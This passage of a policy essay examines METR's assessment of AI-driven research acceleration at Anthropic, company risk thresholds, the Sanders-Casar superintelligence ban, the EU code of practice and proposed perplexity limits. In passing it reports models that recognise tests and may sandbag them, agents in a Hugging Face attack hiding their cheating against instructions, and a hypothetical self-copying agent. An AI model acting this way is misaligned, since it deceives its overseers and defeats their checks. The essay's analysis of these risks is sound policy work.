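| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
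| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| The same, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR's overall judgment, which allowed for a range of 1.3 to 3, also drew on evidence that METR could not publish. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous, and that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could have made the later increase look larger than it was. The new, unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

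METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. One employee said the largest of these was probably hiring. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried many more ideas. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

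Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including some key measurements and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

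The redactions may be justified, since publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the race that METR was trying to measure. A government evaluator bound by secrecy could check the evidence without making it public. METR's position is less secure because it depends on companies for access, which it recognises it could lose by criticising their redactions. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

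### The figure in the August risk report

METR also checked an earlier statement by Anthropic. In August, the company wrote in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible.

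METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" was therefore accurate, but the difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording understated how close the company was to a threshold that readers would have wanted to know about.

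METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. The review also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Risk can be low even if the threshold has been crossed, because an early-warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arises.

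### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of the people who produce it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to show why. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Suppose, as in "AI 2027", that computing power and better methods contributed equally to progress before the acceleration, and that computing power keeps growing at the old rate. Methods must then improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, these matter about equally, and the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that pace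 through labour alone therefore requires nine times (3²) as much effective labour.

Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra thinks the present figure may be about ten. That is close to the result of an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff rated themselves about twelve times as fast with the best internal model. METR gave the poll little weight because people had voted with emoji.

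Other evidence is consistent with a large effect on researchers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, applied several economic models to this figure and estimated with each that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. These estimates assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful for AI-written code.

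If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays would bring total labour to 4.1 times the human share. Under the same model, methods would then improve about twice as fast (the square root of 4.1), and overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast, not four times. An agent's hour could be worth much less or much more than a researcher's, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of its value.

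Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The first conclusion follows fairly directly from METR's central estimate, but the second depends on the acceleration continuing to cause further acceleration. A doubling that took ten times the labour is also evidence that limited computing power and harder problems strongly slow progress.

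### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic announced its own decision in its IPO documents, and Zinner compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, citing its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build.

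The company said it had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. In effect, Anthropic had applied its safeguards to models it had not yet released, and perhaps not yet built.

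A company has good reason to act on a forecast, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and waiting for a clear trend means responding late. If Anthropic acts and the acceleration fades, it will have kept more records and done more security research than it needed, a minor mistake that is easy to reverse. If it waits and the acceleration continues, it might not be able to reconstruct what its AI systems did to their successors. Collingridge's test of corrigibility therefore favours acting on the forecast.

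But this reasoning works this well only because the consequences of meeting the threshold are mild. If meeting it meant halting development, the company would have a strong financial reason not to share its researchers' expectations. A stock-market filing creates some pressure to acknowledge them, since investors can sue a company that hides a material risk.

Anthropic's published forecast also cannot be scored, because the company has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. A public estimate, such as a 70% chance of at least 2.5 times the baseline pace by June 2027, would let outsiders judge the company's foresight later while revealing little about its methods.

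### Present models as evidence about later ones

OpenAI's roadmap puts eighteen months between the intern and the automated researcher. At twice the earlier pace, a developer would make three years' worth of progress in that time. METR's finding that the July models posed little catastrophic risk is therefore weak evidence about a system due in March 2028, as METR's reasoning about the threshold implies. Developers plan to test the models in between, which is better than judging the last one now. But those models will also help build their successors, so a flaw missed in testing could affect the next model before anyone tests it.

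The tests are becoming harder to interpret. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe using AI investigators to examine 19 tests of alignment (whether models behave as people intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises what is being tested might behave well only during alignment tests, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities so that it seems to fall below a threshold.

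Anthropic's rule about the pace of progress has an advantage here, because a model that can deliberately fail a research task would find it much harder to hide that the whole company was improving its models twice as fast. But measuring the pace does not show whether the models are aligned, so it cannot replace alignment tests. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring, which would make this weakness a reason to slow down.

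### Self-grading and revised thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* compares the outside checks listed for GPT-5.5. Outside organisations examined the model's abilities in biology and hacking and its tendency to hide what it can do, but none examined self-improvement. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's roadmap leads to an automated researcher.

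Outside critics had the same worry after the Hugging Face attack in July, when OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High rather than Critical for hacking. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if the attack did not count as Critical, the company needed to explain how its threshold worked. The article also suggests that the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Even informed outsiders could not tell from the published rule whether the model met the Critical threshold.

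An outside review can find errors in a risk report without overturning its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It found the company's own evidence inadequate, since Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticized the report for overlooking the danger of a large acceleration before full automation, a danger that became the central issue that autumn.

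A company can also change its rules as its models approach the thresholds those rules set. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In March of that year, Anthropic had split its threshold for AI research in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, explaining that it had learned about the old one's shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic lists four later versions, the last of which took effect on 8 July, four months before it announced that it had met the threshold.

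Some revision is sensible, because in 2023 nobody knew how to measure AI's contribution to research, and a rule that developers could never correct would go against Collingridge's advice. Anthropic publishes copies with each change marked, so readers can see where it has weakened or strengthened a promise. A change is harder to defend if a company makes it because a threshold has become inconvenient, but outsiders will rarely be able to prove that motive.

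Competition gives companies another reason to revise. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes a revision in which OpenAI dropped its two lowest risk levels and began to study new dangers, such as models that conceal their abilities or resist shutdown. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that, in the same revision, OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. For a related reason, Anthropic separates its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

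These replies are reasonable for a single company, because stopping alone might only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But if every company reasons this way, each one's safeguards depend on those of its least cautious competitor. Pachocki's answer is to make the companies' policies mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. OpenAI also wants the law to require public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement. In the meantime, it has promised to keep publishing its own figures. These would let readers track progress towards an automated researcher but would not give outsiders the power to delay it.

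## Rules for superintelligence before it is built

OpenAI and Anthropic judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. Lawmakers in Washington, regulators in Brussels and OpenAI's leaders have each proposed or written rules that would involve outsiders in that judgment. The rules are meant to take effect before anyone builds superintelligence, so the people drafting them have had to decide what counts as getting close to it.

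### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Under the bill, a system would count as superintelligent if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

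Both halves of this definition are hard to apply. One half depends heavily on whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist, because current models already beat most adults on many written exams. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader still, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks. The other half would require testing whether a machine could overthrow humanity, which nobody can do safely.

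The bill therefore also bans warning signs. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it names six "precursor" traits, which it treats as possible steps towards superintelligence. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up
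- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any one of these traits, even inside a company. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

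The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which its sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days, and GPT-4 probably passed it in 2023. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so anyone able to delay the staffing could prolong it. Companies would then need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

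### The sponsors' case and the main objection

Sanders told reporters that if the leaders of AI companies acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar adds that no other industry sets its safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

Sanders's announcement also cited the attack on Hugging Face in July. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The attack is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its current agents, but it supports stricter containment more directly than it supports a permanent ban on a much more capable system.

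Some people who build these systems support the ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) cites Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people should not take the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

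The main objection is that the precursor traits describe AI that people already use. Reason points out that the sponsors, in their own press release, credit today's models with two of them, hacking and automating research to build smarter AI. People could argue about whether doubling the pace of research "greatly" accelerates it, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

Reason is right about how far the bill reaches, but that isn't a mistake, since the sponsors openly want to halt the most advanced work now. A law that banned only the final catastrophe would also be impossible to enforce in time. The list's real weakness is that it sets no thresholds. It could cover a chatbot that bluffs at poker, because bluffing deceives humans, or a good chemistry tutor, because its lessons give some help to a would-be poisoner.

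Banning a system for any one of six traits also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose testers check a harmless model for each trait, and each test wrongly finds the trait 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The protocol on blinding lasers avoided this problem by banning one kind of device and using an eye test to define the injury.

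Other critics share the sponsors' worry but disagree with their remedy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement. The full bill mentions that term once and does not define it.

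### Forecasting duties in the EU's code of practice

The European Union takes a less drastic approach and requires developers to look for dangers in advance. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the American bill. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they are obeying the law.

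Every signatory with such a model must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. For each, the code sets out a chain of duties, illustrated here with an invented company:

| Duty | What the developer does | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk scenarios | Works out how the model could cause the harm | An agent copies itself to rented servers and nobody can shut it down |
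| Risk tiers | Sets measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached | In tests, the agent copies itself successfully in over 10% of attempts |
| Safeguards | Describes what each tier will require | A separate system that monitors every agent and can cut its access |
| Timing | Estimates when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far | 25% within 12 months, 45% within 18 months |

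The timing estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose the monitoring system takes 12 months to build. If the invented company starts now, the estimate gives a 25% chance that its models reach the tier before the system is ready. If it waits six months, the chance is 45%. The company could still hold the model back in either case, but it would then be under pressure to release a finished product.

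This is a sensible use of a forecast because reaching the tier triggers the safeguard, whatever the forecast date. A wrong date makes the preparations early or late but doesn't change what the company has to do. But AI abilities have often arrived years before forecasters expected them, and a company can also put off the expense by naming a late date. Like ETICA's lists of ethical issues, the scenarios can only cover harms that somebody has thought of.

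The code also forbids signatories to proceed if they find the risks unacceptable, but each signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can examine the reasoning. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is easier to see which companies have signed the code than which have complied with it. By August 2025 about two dozen had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. The leading Chinese developers had not signed.

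Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies with tiers and safeguards, which match part of what the code requires. But Anthropic's November forecast had no date, and OpenAI's target of March 2028 is a goal rather than an estimate of when its models will pass a risk tier. Signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders therefore cannot score the companies' forecasts as they can the expert panel's.

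### Altman and Brockman's moving limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, companies would need adequate safeguards before each step up. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

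They want an agreement because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies game theory to the problem. All the companies might be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

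An agreed limit needs a number that every company can measure. Pachocki had suggested one on 22 November: perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

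Suppose a model reads "The cat sat" one token at a time and gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

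Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, give the figures that OpenAI published for its models on its own private code. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
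| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Models that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |

Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks, which companies can interpret as they like and which become outdated within months. Perplexity also helps in judging a system in advance, because developers can often predict a large model's loss from much smaller models, as OpenAI reported doing for GPT-4 in 2023. A company could therefore learn that a planned model would cross the limit before paying to train it.

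However, developers can predict a model's loss without knowing what the model will do. OpenAI could match 0.76 to new mathematical results only after it had a model at that level. A limit of 0.70, for example, would rest on a guess about which abilities appear there, and a small error could matter a great deal because the figures in the table are so close together.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that each company measures its models on its own code, so the scales are not comparable. The difference between the scales could easily hide a violation. If a model has a loss of 0.84 on one company's code, replacing a tenth of that code with standard passages that the model predicts almost perfectly would lower the loss to about 0.76 without any change in the model.

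An outside body could solve that problem fairly simply by keeping a secret collection of text and testing every company's models on it. It would have to measure loss per character, because models divide text into tokens differently. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

Kaplan objects that perplexity misses a large part of what makes a model capable, and this objection is much harder to answer. Perplexity applies to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. A limit on loss would treat them as equally advanced.

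Kaplan concludes that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The scenario "AI 2027" illustrates the danger, since its models learn to look honest while being rewarded for success at difficult tasks. It is uncertain whether real models would respond in the same way, but a safety rule should not encourage training that might have this effect.

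Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure. Under a limit, a company would gain by making its model look weak. It might, for instance, leave most computer code out of pretraining so that the model scores badly on a test made of code, then teach the model to program afterwards.

Anthropic would rather compare several measures at once, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). That would detect the difference between GPT-4o and o1, but companies would have to decide what to do when the measures disagree. Stopping when any measure crosses its threshold would bring back the false alarms of the precursor list, while stopping only when all of them do would miss a dangerous model that was weak in one area. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's index, which is as private as OpenAI's code.

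Altman and Brockman offered some evidence that a company can stop when it wants to. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". But a company can end a voluntary pause on its own, whatever its rivals have agreed.

### Resilience instead of early limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable for policy, reject limits based on speculative dangers. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should build resilience now so that society can better handle unexpected developments later. They favour measures useful under many futures, such as reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers and using AI to find flaws in software before attackers do. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would make society more fragile,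 because many people would depend on the same few systems.

Narayanan has since called a closed loop, in which AI systems would build their own successors, "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or computing power. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential, and thinks this keeps them in control as long as they have enough opportunities to check what the AI is doing. A closed loop could remove those opportunities.

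This brings a leading sceptic close to Casar's skinny bill. Their agreement is useful because an inspector could ask today who approves each stage of a company's research, without forecasting what the next model will be able to do. The law would still need to define approval well, because an employee who accepts 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each and exercises little control.

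The usual reply to the resilience argument is that some harms may be impossible to correct. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less, because developers could add the equivalent of millions of researchers by running copies of AI systems. Institutions would then have less time to learn from one accident before the next. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also considers opportunities to act that close early and mechanisms that could lock in a society's values. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar warning from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic.

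Learning from failure can be a bad policy even if it works nearly every time. Suppose a society expects to learn from 20 serious AI accidents, and each has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one is unrecoverable is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that nobody knows the probability is 1%. If it were one in a million, the total would be about 0.002%, and a ban would be hard to justify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 10% chance of extinction, which it attributes to some leading experts, as a reason to consider a treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades. That figure is open to the same criticism. Even so, resilience is not neutral between the possible futures, because it works only if society survives the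 first serious failures.

### What the rules need to know, and what mistakes would cost

The Collingridge dilemma gives a way to compare the proposals. A rule adopted early has to rely on poor information, so it matters how soon people would discover a mistake and how cheaply they could undo it:

| Approach | What people must know in advance | How they could reverse it | Cost of a false alarm | How it could miss a harm |
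| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | Which traits lead to superintelligence | Repeal the law | Lost research and medical advances | The danger comes from another country or an unlisted trait |
| EU code | Which harms to examine and roughly when to prepare | Revise the tiers and safeguards | Paperwork and unnecessary safeguards | A company overlooks a scenario or accepts too much risk |
| Moving limit | Which score marks danger | Raise the limit by agreement | Delay for the companies that signed | A model becomes dangerous while its score stays within the limit |
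| Resilience | Which defences would help in many futures | Stop paying for them | Some wasted money | The first failure is too severe to recover from |

A permanent ban is harder to correct than it appears, because people would first have to learn that it was unnecessary, and the best evidence would come from studying systems that nobody could legally build. The bill's temporary pause is better, because its supporters need to know only that present safeguards are inadequate, and it ends without a repeal. But if the computing power available for training tripled every year, developers would have nine times as much after a two-year pause, and the first models trained afterwards might be a much larger advance than anyone had tested before.

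The EU code has the opposite strengths. A company that prepares for a danger that never comes loses some money, and once the date in its estimate has passed, it will be clear whether the forecast was wrong. Outsiders can learn from a wrong forecast only if they can see it, so the Commission could publish old estimates after a year or two, when they would reveal little to competitors.

Resilience wastes the least if the danger proves imaginary, and it leaves governments free to add stronger rules later. In *Import AI 473* (September 2026), Anthropic co-founder Clark described a strategy from the research organisation RAND that also tries to keep options open. RAND recommends preparing society for disruption, developing technology to verify agreements, and planning how to respond to a crisis. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives available. It also answers part of the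 objection about irreversible harm, because a government that has already developed verification technology can agree to a pause much faster than one that has to invent it during an emergency.

A moving limit, which looks like the most flexible of the four, is easy to raise but hard to lower. Companies can raise it whenever their safeguards improve. If they discover it was too high, they already have the dangerous model, someone may have copied it, and rivals know it can be built. Whoever sets the first limit should therefore set it below their best guess of where the danger starts. If that is too cautious, the companies will lose some months before they agree to raise it.
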